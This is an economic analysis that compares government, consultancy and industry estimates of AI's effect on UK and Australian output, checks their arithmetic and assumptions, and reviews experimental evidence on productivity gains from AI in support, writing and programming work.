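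The UK government published its method in *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a free training programme. The calculation starts with the OECD's slow, medium and fast scenarios, in which AI adds an average of 0.39, 0.97 or 1.27 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over ten years. To estimate how much of the gain would arrive by 2030, six years into that period, the government assumed that the gain grows in step with adoption.

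In the medium scenario, adoption starts at 5% of firms in 2024 and reaches 47% in 2034, growing by the same factor each year (about 25%). The calculation is:

- adoption in 2030: 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^0.6 = 19.2%
- share of the final adoption level reached by 2030: 19.2 ÷ 47 = 40.8%
- productivity gain by 2034: 1.0097^10 − 1 = 10.1%
- productivity gain by 2030: 10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%
- extra GVA in 2030: 4.1% × £2,840 billion = £117 billion

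The £2,840 billion is the GVA that the department expects in 2030, based on growth forecasts from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official budget forecaster. The explainer works through only the medium scenario, but the same equations reproduce both ends of the published range. The last two rows of the table are corrections that the government has not published.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
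|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Adoption in 2030 | 15% | 19% | 22% |
| Productivity gain by 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Share of that gain reached by 2030 | 49% | 41% | 37% |
| Extra GVA in 2030 | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |
| Counting only the rise in adoption after 2024 | £44 billion | £97 billion | £120 billion |
| Subtracting the gain from 2024 adoption | £36 billion | £87 billion | £110 billion |

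Tying the gain to adoption was a cautious choice. If the department had assumed that productivity would grow by an extra 0.97% a year from 2024, the medium result for 2030 would have been £169 billion.

### A gain that was already there

The British forecast counts AI's early contribution twice. For 2024, when adoption is 5%, the formula gives a productivity gain of 1.1%, worth about £28 billion. Measured GVA for 2024 already includes whatever AI contributed that year, but the department uses that measurement as the base for its 2030 forecast and then adds the full gain on top.

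There are two ways to correct this. The first applies if the 10.1% is growth between 2024 and 2034, as the department's compounding implies. The gain should then start at zero in 2024 and rise in proportion to adoption growth. By 2030, adoption has risen by 14.2 of an eventual 42 percentage points, or 33.8% of the total increase, so the medium result becomes £97 billion.

The other correction is probably better. Filippucci and colleagues explain that their earlier papers, including the one the department used, measured the total gain from the expected level of adoption. The 10.1% would then include the gain that firms had already achieved in 2024. Subtracting that gain, 1.1 points, from the 4.1% leaves 3.1%, or £87 billion.

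In their newer paper, from March 2026, the OECD economists count only the gains still to come. Three months later, the UK government repeated the range of £55 billion to £140 billion. The government could defend the higher amounts as AI's whole contribution in 2030, compared with a Britain that had never used AI. But the explainer describes them as an addition to GVA, and the GVA forecast they are added to already includes the gain from 2024.

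### Other weak points in the British figure

In the same paper, Filippucci and colleagues warn that their estimates "should not be simply added to existing growth projections", because such projections usually assume some technological progress already. The department's last step was to apply the gain to an OBR forecast, so there is probably some overlap, but nobody can say how much without knowing what the forecasters assumed about AI.

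The department used the OBR's forecast from March 2025. The OBR has since lowered its forecast for UK productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*. Even if this cut applied every year until 2030, the medium result would fall by only about £2 billion.

The adoption rates affect the result much more. Filippucci and colleagues estimated the 5% rate for 2024 from the UK's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries, rather than from a survey, because British data on AI use were too hard to compare with other countries'. The department then inferred the numbers from a chart in their paper. Starting from 3% instead would give £96 billion in the medium scenario, and 7% would give £134 billion.

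The department also chose a curve that never levels off, whereas the OECD economists expect adoption to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, with a ceiling at 100% of firms, would put adoption at 22% in 2030 and the gain at £136 billion, before any correction for 2024.

The department's curve keeps getting steeper, so it also implies very fast growth in later years. In the medium scenario, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth in 2030 and about 2 points in 2034. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR estimates a boost of up to 0.8 points within ten years, most of it in the second half of that period. Both expect most of the gain to come late, but the department's medium scenario reaches the OBR's upper limit several years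 earlier.

The £117 billion figure also assumes that AI saves capital as well as labour. If AI saves only labour, the OECD's gains shrink to roughly 60% of their size, and the figure falls to about £70 billion.

The UK government calls the estimate highly uncertain, and these tests support that, but the caveat was not widely repeated. *UK Government aims to upskill 10 million workers with AI skills hub* (Holyrood, 2026) reports that ministers were citing £140 billion, the top of the range, on the day the explainer appeared. On the same day, *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), a blog post from the government agency Skills England, put AI's potential at £400 billion by 2030.

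### Comparing the two

The Commission's estimate for Australia is 4.3% of the economy over ten years. Britain's medium scenario reaches 4.1% in six years and 10.1% in ten. Applied to Australia's GDP, the ten-year British figure would be A$271 billion a year. Britain's slow scenario would give A$106 billion, which is close to the Commission's estimate.

Much of the difference comes from exposure and the average gain per task. In their medium and fast scenarios, the OECD economists include tasks that AI can speed up only with additional software, which brings exposure to between 30% and 60%, depending on the country, while the Commission uses 20%. The OECD's average gain per task is 30%, compared with the Commission's 16.4%. The Commission's high adoption rate offsets only part of these differences.

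### What the models contain about rules and harm

The government had asked the Productivity Commission to quantify the benefits of its proposed reforms where possible. The Commission did this for reforms to improve data use but acknowledged that it could not do so directly for its AI reforms. Instead, it presented AI's overall effect on productivity as one of its "useful benchmarks for understanding potential reform impacts".

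Within the Commission's model, A$116 billion is at most a ceiling on what a rule could cost. None of the model's seven equations has a term for regulation, so the result is the same with or without mandatory guardrails. Each percentage point off the 70% adoption rate lowers GDP by about A$1.7 billion a year, so the model could be used to calculate the guardrails' cost from their effect on adoption. The Commission did not estimate how much, if at all, the guardrails would reduce adoption.

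Compliance costs are also missing, because the test of whether AI pays off compares the cost of the system with the labour it saves and leaves out audits, documentation and legal advice. In the same appendix, the Commission does estimate such costs for existing privacy law, putting direct spending by about 10,000 firms with a turnover of at least A$50 million at around A$2 billion a year. An equivalent estimate for the guardrails would have been harder, because the government had not settled which models they would cover.

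The British equations contain only adoption, productivity growth and GVA, but the same explainer also estimates the effect of a single policy, the training programme. The UK government calculates that the programme will add more than £7.5 billion a year if it reaches 10 million workers and raises the output of each by 1%. The 1% is an assumption about the programme itself, and the result is about a fifteenth of the £117 billion that AI as a whole adds in the medium scenario. Neither government published a similar calculation for a safety rule alongside its headline figure.

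Economists can build regulation into such a model. In the International Monetary Fund study *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues model firms' decisions to adopt AI. They find that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could together raise the output gains from AI by two thirds. That figure combines the effects of both changes, and "regulatory constraints" covers much more than safety rules.

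A rule that stopped domestic adoption of AI would be very expensive. Filippucci and colleagues simulated countries that use no AI while all others do. The typical OECD country still gains from cheaper imports but loses sales to more productive competitors, and its income per person grows only about 0.03 percentage points a year faster than in a world without AI. No safety rule under discussion in Australia or Britain would go nearly that far, so the simulation is of little use for estimating the cost of testing or disclosure rules.

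Neither calculation includes harm, and neither does the formula behind them. On the British side, Filippucci and colleagues list manipulative algorithms, addictive content and AI-enabled cyberattacks among the risks their framework does not capture. A cyberattack that shuts a factory for a week reduces GVA, so a rule that prevented such attacks could raise the total the department was trying to estimate.

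## Estimates from consultancies and technology companies

The British government's AI strategy of January 2025 used a figure of £400 billion from a report that Google had commissioned. The government later calculated its own, much lower estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion. A comparable Australian figure, A$115 billion a year, comes from Microsoft and an industry association. Politicians, agencies and companies continued to repeat the £400 billion and A$115 billion figures for years, often without their original conditions.

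### The path of Britain's £400 billion

Public First, a London consultancy, estimated in *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) that AI could be worth more than £400 billion to Britain by 2030, equivalent to growth of 2.6% a year. Google added in its announcement, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), that this would happen "under the right conditions". It also used the figure in a policy paper for the UK.

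Public First's estimate entered government policy through the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers. The plan says AI adoption could grow the economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030. It cites Public First's report in a footnote but leaves out the qualification that this growth depends on the right conditions. The figure appears at the start of a passage on what keeps private firms from adopting AI, and the plan covers regulation elsewhere.

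Three months later, Google and Public First's *AI Works* (2025), a report on training people to use AI, described the same estimate as £400 billion "in annual economic growth" and said that up to half of this depended on workers adopting AI and using it productively. Stanton's *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* (2025), on Public First's website, gave the figure as "up to £400 billion", although it had been presented as a minimum in 2023. Skills England's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) also used "up to" and named both Google's report and the Action Plan.

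On 26 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a written question from the Conservative Ben Spencer about the evidence for the £400 billion figure. Stan (2026) reported in *UK now puts AI’s 2030 boost at £120bn* that Narayan told Parliament Google had commissioned the report and gave the government's own range, with a central estimate of £120 billion. He did not withdraw the £400 billion figure. Google's name was already in the report's title, which Clifford cited in a footnote, but 21 months passed before a minister stated the company's role in answer to a question.

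### What anyone can check in Public First's method

Public First described its calculation in six steps:

1. Take about 17,000 work tasks from O*NET, a public US database of some 800 occupations.
2. Have a language model rate how likely AI is to cut the time for each task by at least half.
3. Weight the tasks by their importance, frequency and relevance to each occupation.
4. Work out the share of each occupation that AI could automate, and combine the results using US employment and wages.
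5. Match the American occupations to British ones.
6. Assume that the full effect takes 10 to 20 years to arrive.

Other researchers could roughly repeat the first five steps, although a different language model might rate the tasks differently. They could not reproduce the £400 billion estimate, because the method section does not include the task scores, the adoption path to 2030 or the conversion into pounds.

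Other numbers in the same report allow rough checks of the £400 billion figure. British GVA was about £2.4 trillion in 2023. Growth of 2.6% a year for six years would raise it by £400 billion. The figure is therefore best read as a yearly amount in 2030, which fits its later description as annual. It is about 14% of the £2.84 trillion the government expects the economy to produce that year.

Public First also estimated that generative AI tools could save the average worker over 100 hours a year. If people work around 1,600 hours a year, this would raise output by 6% to 7%, or a little under £200 billion in 2030. That is close to the half of the total that *AI Works* attributes to workers' use of AI, but the published method does not account for the other half.

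The estimate of £400 billion by 2030 is also hard to reconcile with an effect that takes 10 to 20 years to build up. If the effect built up evenly from 2023, between 35% and 70% of it would have arrived by 2030. If £400 billion is that share, the full effect would be £570 billion to £1.1 trillion a year, or 20% to 40% of the economy. If £400 billion is the full effect, Public First dated it too early.

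The estimate of tax revenue also doesn't fit well with another figure in the same chapter. Public First expects the £400 billion to bring in £200 billion for public services. Earlier, it put the extra revenue from an economy 16% larger at just over £150 billion, even though 16% of the British economy was also close to £400 billion.

Even so, £400 billion may not be too high. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, and a language model would probably rate more of the same tasks as suitable for AI today. But nobody outside Public First can say which assumptions the estimate depends on, so outsiders can't update it. Ebrahimi (2023) also noted in *Google*, a news article about the launch, that the estimate ignored the effects on some jobs and businesses.

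### Australia's A$115 billion

The Australian figure has a much more detailed method. *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, estimates that generative AI could add A$45 billion, A$75 billion or A$115 billion a year by 2030, depending on how fast firms adopt it. The Tech Council is an association of technology companies. According to SBS's *How AI tools could add $115 billion a year to Australia's economy*, the consultancy Accenture prepared the research.

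The analysts sorted the tasks in O*NET and found that generative AI could automate 22% of working hours and help with another 22%. They then added up three kinds of gain:

- **Productivity (A$30–80 billion):** Workers spend the hours that AI frees on other tasks. The analysts assumed that 7% of those hours would go to waste because some workers would not find other tasks to do.
- **Quality (A$10–25 billion):** An hour of work done with AI's help is worth 20% more in wages. The 20% comes from an older Accenture study, which found that complex work pays that much more than work a machine could do.
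- **New products (A$5–10 billion):** Australian firms win about 2.3% of a global market for generative AI software worth around $220 billion. The 2.3% is Australia's share of the world's technology "unicorns", which the analysts define as start-ups with annual turnover above $1 billion.

For the first of these, they give a formula. If AI automates a share *x* of a worker's hours and the worker puts a share *t* of the freed time to use, then:

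rise in output per hour = *xt* ÷ (1 − *x*(1 − *t*))

If 10% of hours are automated and 90% of the freed time is put to use, output per hour rises by 9%. In the fastest scenario, firms use AI for 33% of the hours it could automate, or 7.3% of all hours, and the formula gives a rise of about 6.8%. The corresponding gain is A$80 billion, which is 6.8% of A$1.2 trillion, less than half of Australia's GDP. This suggests that the wage and output data used for the estimate cover only part of the economy, or that the automated hours are mostly in lower-paid jobs. In either case, the assumptions about adoption and tasks would support a larger number than the one Microsoft publicised.

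Most of the difference between A$45 billion and A$115 billion comes from assumptions about adoption. The analysts fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of Australians using the internet over time, then matched generative AI in 2023 to different years on that curve. Adoption reaches 13% by 2030 if the matching year is 1987, 21% if it is 1990, and 33% if it is 1993. The A$115 billion therefore depends on a historical analogy that nobody could test at the time. The curve is also based on individuals going online, while the report defines adoption as firms building AI into their processes, which is usually slower.

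Microsoft and the Tech Council checked their middle-scenario estimate of A$75 billion against a method by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Martin Baily and Anton Korinek, which gave A$85 billion. The check supports their arithmetic but not their assumptions about adoption, because it used the same adoption scenario.

The A$115 billion estimate rests on some cautious assumptions, including that AI in 2030 would be no more capable than in 2023, a level that turned out to be far too low. According to the report, Australia would get the benefits in any scenario only if it managed certain risks, including biased outputs, loss of privacy and misuse. It includes a recommendation that industry and government establish regulations promoting transparency and accountability. Anyone who cites the A$115 billion as a reason to drop such rules leaves out a condition of the estimate.

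### How A$115 billion spread

Microsoft's press release, *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia's economy by 2030*, used the fastest scenario's figure in its title. In 2024 the Tech Council repeated the figure in a jobs report backed by Microsoft, LinkedIn and Workday. iTnews' *Research predicts AI to create 200,000 jobs in Australia by 2030* reported the figure as a forecast and did not mention the slower scenarios. In March 2024, after a state politician asked about the research, the Tech Council sent it to a New South Wales parliamentary committee and confirmed that it had not been peer reviewed.

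The Productivity Commission's 2024 submission on adopting AI cited an estimate of up to A$115 billion for AI's economic value. At the time, the Commission considered it too difficult to produce a robust estimate of its own. OpenAI's 2025 economic blueprint for Australia also used the A$115 billion figure. In August 2025, the Commission published its own estimate of A$116 billion.

The 2023 estimate of A$115 billion and the Commission's 2025 estimate of A$116 billion are nearly identical by coincidence, so neither confirms the other, though a reader could easily have thought so. The Commission's estimate covers all AI over about ten years and assumes adoption on 70% of suitable tasks. The 2023 estimate covers only generative AI, runs to 2030, assumes adoption on at most 33% and includes sales of new software.

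### BCG's model of the UK

BCG's 2026 model also produces £400 billion, but as a ten-year total. This figure comes from the lowest of three scenarios, which assumes that all firms use only off-the-shelf tools such as chatbots. If six sectors with many jobs exposed to AI, such as finance, also build AI deeply into their work, the total rises to £900 billion. With twelve such sectors, it rises to £1 trillion.

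BCG estimates the gain in total factor productivity for each of 19 sectors by multiplying the productivity gain of workers who use AI, the share of work that AI can affect, and the rise in the share of firms using AI. In a hypothetical sector where the workers' gain is 15% and AI can affect 30% of the work, a 68-percentage-point rise in adoption raises total factor productivity by 3.1%. BCG then divides this by a labour share of 0.57 to get a 5.4% rise in output per hour.

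Adoption rises from 8% of firms in 2026 to 76% in 2036, along a curve that BCG fitted to the spread of the internet in Britain:

adoption in year *t* = 0.908 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.399 × (*t* − *t*₀)))

The 0.908 is the ceiling, the 0.399 sets the steepness, and *t*₀ is the moment of fastest growth. Starting at 8% in 2026 puts that moment in late 2031. BCG published only the ten-year totals, but its equations are complete enough to calculate the gain in each year:

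| Year | Firms using AI | Gain with off-the-shelf tools | Gain with deep use in 12 sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 16% | £9 billion | £23 billion |
| 2030 | 29% | £24 billion | £61 billion |
| 2032 | 47% | £44 billion | £111 billion |
| 2034 | 64% | £64 billion | £159 billion |
| 2036 | 76% | £78 billion | £195 billion |
| Total, 2027–2036 | | £400 billion | £1,000 billion |

BCG's £400 billion scenario adds about £24 billion in 2030, a sixteenth of Public First's estimate for that year.

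BCG describes its estimates as conservative. It assumes that AI does not improve, leaves out new products and industries, and uses a default gain of 15%, while other studies apply 30% everywhere. The 15% is the average of 15 results, ranging from 2.5% to 45.9%, for common tasks such as scheduling and email.

Several other choices push the result up. Where a source gave a range of productivity gains, BCG took the upper limit, so a study reporting gains of 10% to 30% would count as 30%. Like the OECD, BCG also treats every hour saved as an hour of extra output. If workers used only half of the saved time productively, all three totals would halve. BCG also assumes 64% adoption in 2034, which is higher than the 60% in the OECD's fastest scenario.

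The starting point of 8% is the most questionable choice. It counts only firms that process data with machine learning, while about 35% of British firms use AI of some kind. BCG argues that the narrow measure better captures the use that raises productivity, which makes sense for the scenarios with deep adoption. But the first scenario is about ordinary chatbots and writing assistants, which many of the 35% already use. Starting from 35% would reduce the rise in adoption from 68 percentage points to 41 and cut the gain in 2036 by about 40%, from £78 billion to £47 billion.

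BCG's two publications also differ on which workers the first scenario counts. The method note includes only those in the two most exposed of four groups of occupations, while the article includes a third group. Readers can find such problems, and recalculate the results, only because BCG published its equations. That makes its model far more useful for a policy argument than Public First's, even though BCG sells advice on adopting AI.

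### Adding up uses and simulating the economy

Two older methods produced some of the best-known global figures. The consultancy McKinsey used one of them in *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023). It listed 63 business uses of the technology, estimated what each would be worth to the firms adopting it, and arrived at US$2.6 trillion to US$4.4 trillion a year. If firms in a country spent 10 billion a year on customer service and AI could save 30% of it, that use would be worth 3 billion a year. Analysts do the same for marketing, programming and other uses, then add up the results.

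A list of uses helps in judging a law because readers can pick out the uses the law would cover. The total is less reliable as an estimate of AI's effect on GDP. If a shop sells more because AI writes better advertisements, part of its gain comes from sales that competitors would otherwise have made, so the economy as a whole may not benefit.

In *Sizing the prize* (2017), the accounting and consulting firm PwC first estimated how much AI would raise productivity and improve products. It then put these effects into a model of the whole economy, in which households, firms and governments trade with one another and prices adjust until supply equals demand. In the model, world GDP in 2030 was 14% higher than it would be without AI, a gain of US$15.7 trillion. UK GDP was 10.3% higher, a gain of about £232 billion.

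Such a simulation accounts for workers changing jobs and for one industry's gains lowering another's costs, which adding up the value of individual uses does not. It could also include a safety rule, for instance as an extra cost for certain firms. But the result still depends on the effects the economists put in, which they had to guess in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. In 2025, PwC estimated that AI could add up to 15 percentage points to world output by 2035. PwC made this gain conditional on responsible deployment and public trust, so safety rules that increased trust would help achieve it.

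### If AI costs 30% more to deploy

McKinsey's newer *The AI value curve* puts the value of applying AI to existing work at US$2.52 trillion a year worldwide, according to the Free Press Journal's October 2026 article *AI Could Generate $2.52 Trillion Annually*. McKinsey presents the analysis as a way to find where automation is most cost-effective. If deployment cost 30% more, the worldwide value would fall to US$1.67 trillion, and the value for the United States would fall from US$960 billion to US$640 billion. McKinsey calls this a modelled scenario and does not predict that costs will rise.

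A 30% increase in cost removes about a third of the value. In an invented example, an AI system costs a firm 60 a year and saves it 100 in labour, for a net gain of 40. If the cost rises by 30% to 78, the gain drops to 22. Another system costs 80 and also saves 100. A 30% increase would raise its cost to 104, so the firm would stop using it and lose the whole gain of 20.

This figure is closer to a marginal effect than the other consultancy figures, because it shows how the total responds when one thing changes. If the response is proportional, a rule that made every deployment 1% more expensive would reduce the worldwide total by about US$28 billion a year, or 1.1%. Someone could therefore use the estimate to argue against a costly rule, but would first have to show how much the rule adds to the cost of deployment. The 30% is not an estimate of that added cost, and higher prices from AI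 companies would reduce the total in the same way as paperwork.

Most safety rules would also apply to only some deployments. Financial services, education and healthcare account for US$1.25 trillion of McKinsey's total, almost exactly half. Laws on high-risk AI often cover uses in these sectors, but they typically apply to decisions such as who gets a loan or a university place. Much of the value probably comes from more routine work, like writing letters and summarising records.

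### Whether the sponsor affects the result

The British estimates can be compared for a single year. The BCG amounts below are calculated from its equations.

| Estimate | Who commissioned or produced it | Extra output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2023 | Google | over £400 billion |
| UK government, 2026 | the government itself | £55–140 billion |
| BCG, 2026 | BCG itself | £24–61 billion |

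BCG counts only the gains from firms that adopt AI after 2026. Including the 8% of firms that already used it would raise BCG's range to about £33–84 billion. Google's figure is about five to twelve times that adjusted estimate and about three to seven times the government's.

This fits the suspicion that funding inflates results, but three estimates are too few to establish it. Estimates by economists who weren't working for technology companies differ by about as much, with Aghion and Bunel's result ten times Acemoglu's. BCG has a commercial interest in AI adoption, but its range is the lowest of the three.

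Another reason for doubt is that Public First's 2023 study of the European Union, also for Google, produced a proportionally smaller estimate. *Google's Impact in the EU27 2023* (Murphy, 2023) puts the figure at €1.2 trillion, or about 8% of the EU's GVA at the time, while the £400 billion for Britain was about 16%. Britain has more office work than much of the EU, which could explain some of the difference. Google sponsored both reports, so the twofold difference comes from something other than the sponsor, whether the method, the time horizon or the economies themselves.

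In Australia the industry and official estimates are close. If the Productivity Commission's estimated A$116 billion builds up evenly over ten years, it reaches about A$81 billion after seven. Microsoft and the Tech Council's middle scenario for seven years ahead is A$75 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the industry figure covers only generative AI, but it shows no sign of a large bias in the modelling.

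Public First states that Google supplied no additional data and does not endorse any of the estimates. That is a reasonable defence of how the consultants did their work, but it has little bearing on how Google used the result. In the report's foreword, the head of Google UK presented the £400 billion as untapped potential for everyone in Britain.

A sponsor can also influence what a report covers. Public First estimated that AI could prevent over £3 billion a year in cybersecurity costs, but the report's method section describes no similar calculation of the costs of attacks that AI makes easier. The report also contains Google's recommendations to the government, including a requirement to assess how new regulation would affect innovation. Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026) again calls for a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", although it also calls for firms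 to stay within clear guardrails.

The sponsors' interests most clearly affected which number they publicised. Microsoft had three scenarios and put the highest in its headline. Governments do this too. British ministers cited £140 billion from a range that began at £55 billion. Knowing who paid for an estimate is therefore a good reason to look for scenarios missing from the press release, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

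## What experiments, surveys and national accounts show about the inputs

Every headline estimate assumes how much AI saves on each task and how widely it is adopted. There is now enough evidence to check both assumptions. Trials have found sizeable savings on many office and programming tasks, though the savings on the finished product are much smaller. Firms are adopting AI quickly, but national productivity statistics show little effect so far. Either the estimates are too high or the gains are still to come.

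### Trials with early models

Acemoglu's task saving of 27% comes from one study of customer support and one of writing, both of which used models that are now several generations old. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company while it introduced an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents hardly gained and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The company didn't assign access at random, which weakens the comparison, but the agents were doing their normal jobs.

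In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals online in early 2023 to write press releases, short reports and delicate emails. A random half could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. People without access took 27 minutes on average, and those with access took 11 minutes less, or about 40%. Professionals who didn't know who had used AI rated the texts from the ChatGPT group 18% higher. A third of that group reported handing in ChatGPT's first draft unedited. Noy and Zhang expect somewhat smaller gains in the real economy because the tasks needed no knowledge of a particular company and little factual precision.

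The largest early result comes from programming. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) paid 95 freelancers to write a small web server in JavaScript, with higher pay for finishing faster. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as people typed, took 71 minutes, compared with 161 for the others. This was 55.8% less time, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

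In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) tested Copilot with 4,867 developers doing their regular jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

The GitHub experiment found that programmers using AI took 55.8% less time. If a task takes a fraction *s* less time, output per hour rises by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), so this saving is equivalent to 126% more output, almost five times the 26% that Cui and colleagues found. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the Cui result as roughly half the GitHub result because it compares the increase in output directly with the time saving.

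### Newer models and longer periods

Merali (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes each. Some worked without AI and the rest used one of 13 language models. Since the basic payment per task was fixed, earnings per minute show how fast people worked. These earnings were 81% higher with AI, which is equivalent to finishing tasks in about 45% less time. Each year of model progress cut the time by another 8%.

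The gains came mostly from analysis and writing tasks. On tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, Merali couldn't distinguish the gain from zero. But participants had only a chat window, and current AI agents can operate such software themselves, so this finding is probably out of date.

Merali also put the results into Acemoglu's formula, which gave a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. If models keep improving at the same rate, people using AI will produce 175% more per hour by the middle of the decade, and 19.9% × 175% × 57% is 19.9%. But the formula uses the fall in cost, not the rise in output, and producing 175% more per hour reduces the time per unit of output by 64%. Using 64% gives 7.2%, or about 11.5% in a logarithmic version of the formula, which some economists prefer for large changes.

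The calculation also assumes that people use AI for every exposed task. The 7.2% falls to 1.7% with Acemoglu's adoption rate of 23%, and to 5.1% with the Productivity Commission's 70%. Even 1.7% is two and a half times Acemoglu's own estimate, so better models raise the estimate substantially, but not to 20% on their own.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools in the first half of 2025. It started a larger experiment that August but judged the new data unreliable, because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If the developers who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment understates the gain. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before (quoted in the Birchtree blog post *an update from the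 study that said devs were actually slower*).

Two studies from 2026 follow developers over years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are finished code changes that developers submit for review. Ten months later, active developers averaged 44 a month, up from 21.

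Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised it by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Monthly spending on one of the company's main AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Because the company set no limit on AI spending, He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry.

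Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The effect of using every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, depends heavily on where one measures it:

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
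|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A press release about "180% more coding activity" and one about "30% more software" could both cite this study accurately.

The Australian estimate can be used to compare all these results on one scale, because the Productivity Commission's total is proportional to its task saving of 21.5%. Any other saving can be substituted while everything else stays the same.

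| Setting | Extra output | Equivalent saving | Australian figure with that saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 15% | 13% | A$70 billion |
| Coding at three companies | 26% | 21% | A$112 billion |
| The Commission's own assumption | 27% | 21.5% | A$116 billion |
| Software releases on GitHub | 30% | 23% | A$125 billion |
| Pull requests at one software company | 46% | 32% | A$170 billion |
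| Short writing tasks | 67% | 40% | A$216 billion |
| Short consulting, analysis and management tasks | 81% | 45% | A$242 billion |
| One JavaScript task | 126% | 56% | A$301 billion |

Results from programming are a poor guide to the whole Australian economy, especially to nursing or farming, but the order of the rows is still informative. The four studies of people doing their own work found savings of 13% to 32%, while the three short experiments, which paid people by the task, found 40% or more. A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same pattern, with gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments and generally less in studies of ordinary rollouts. The Commission's 21.5% is well within the range of the workplace results, so the task saving is not the weakest part of its estimate.

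### Why a saving on a task may not become output

Time savings are larger in trials than in workplaces partly because trials measure the saving on a single task rather than on the whole job. Suppose a piece of software takes ten hours, with four spent writing code and six on planning, checking and release. If AI halves the coding time, the job takes eight hours, so a 50% saving on the task is a 20% saving on the job. The formula accounts for this if its exposed share includes only the four hours of coding. Applying the 50% to all ten hours would overstate the gain by a factor of 2.5.

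The stages also depend on each other. From their results, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next one needs. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and a value well below 1 means not easily. For two stages with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

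output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

When the amount of code and people's capacity to review it are both set at 1, output is 1. Doubling only the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.26. Beyond that, more code adds almost nothing until people can review more of it.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI check the work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers undid changes no more often than before, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure leaves out flaws nobody has noticed.

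If human checking is already the slowest stage, rules that require a person to check AI's output cost more as AI produces more. The benefit of the check is also uncertain. In Merali's experiment, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 on their own, but people using them averaged about 4.35, no better than people using weak models. The people using the best models seem to have edited good drafts down to their own standard. However, Merali didn't test tasks like checking a loan decision for bias, which is a different activity from improving a report.

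There may also be no buyers for the extra output. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the marketplaces, and a growing share of the apps attracted almost no users. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar contrast at an earlier stage of production, with AI writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States but developers' online code contributions rising by only 3.6%.

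Counting releases probably understates the gain somewhat, because a release may contain more features or fewer faults than it used to, and the GitHub data leave out software that companies write for internal use. At the company with the doubling target, the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just cutting their work into smaller pieces.

### How many firms use AI

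Estimates of AI adoption depend on which technologies statisticians ask about. In one British survey, about 8% of firms reported using machine learning and about 35% reported using AI of any kind. The 35% figure is already above the 30% that the UK government's slow scenario reaches in 2034.

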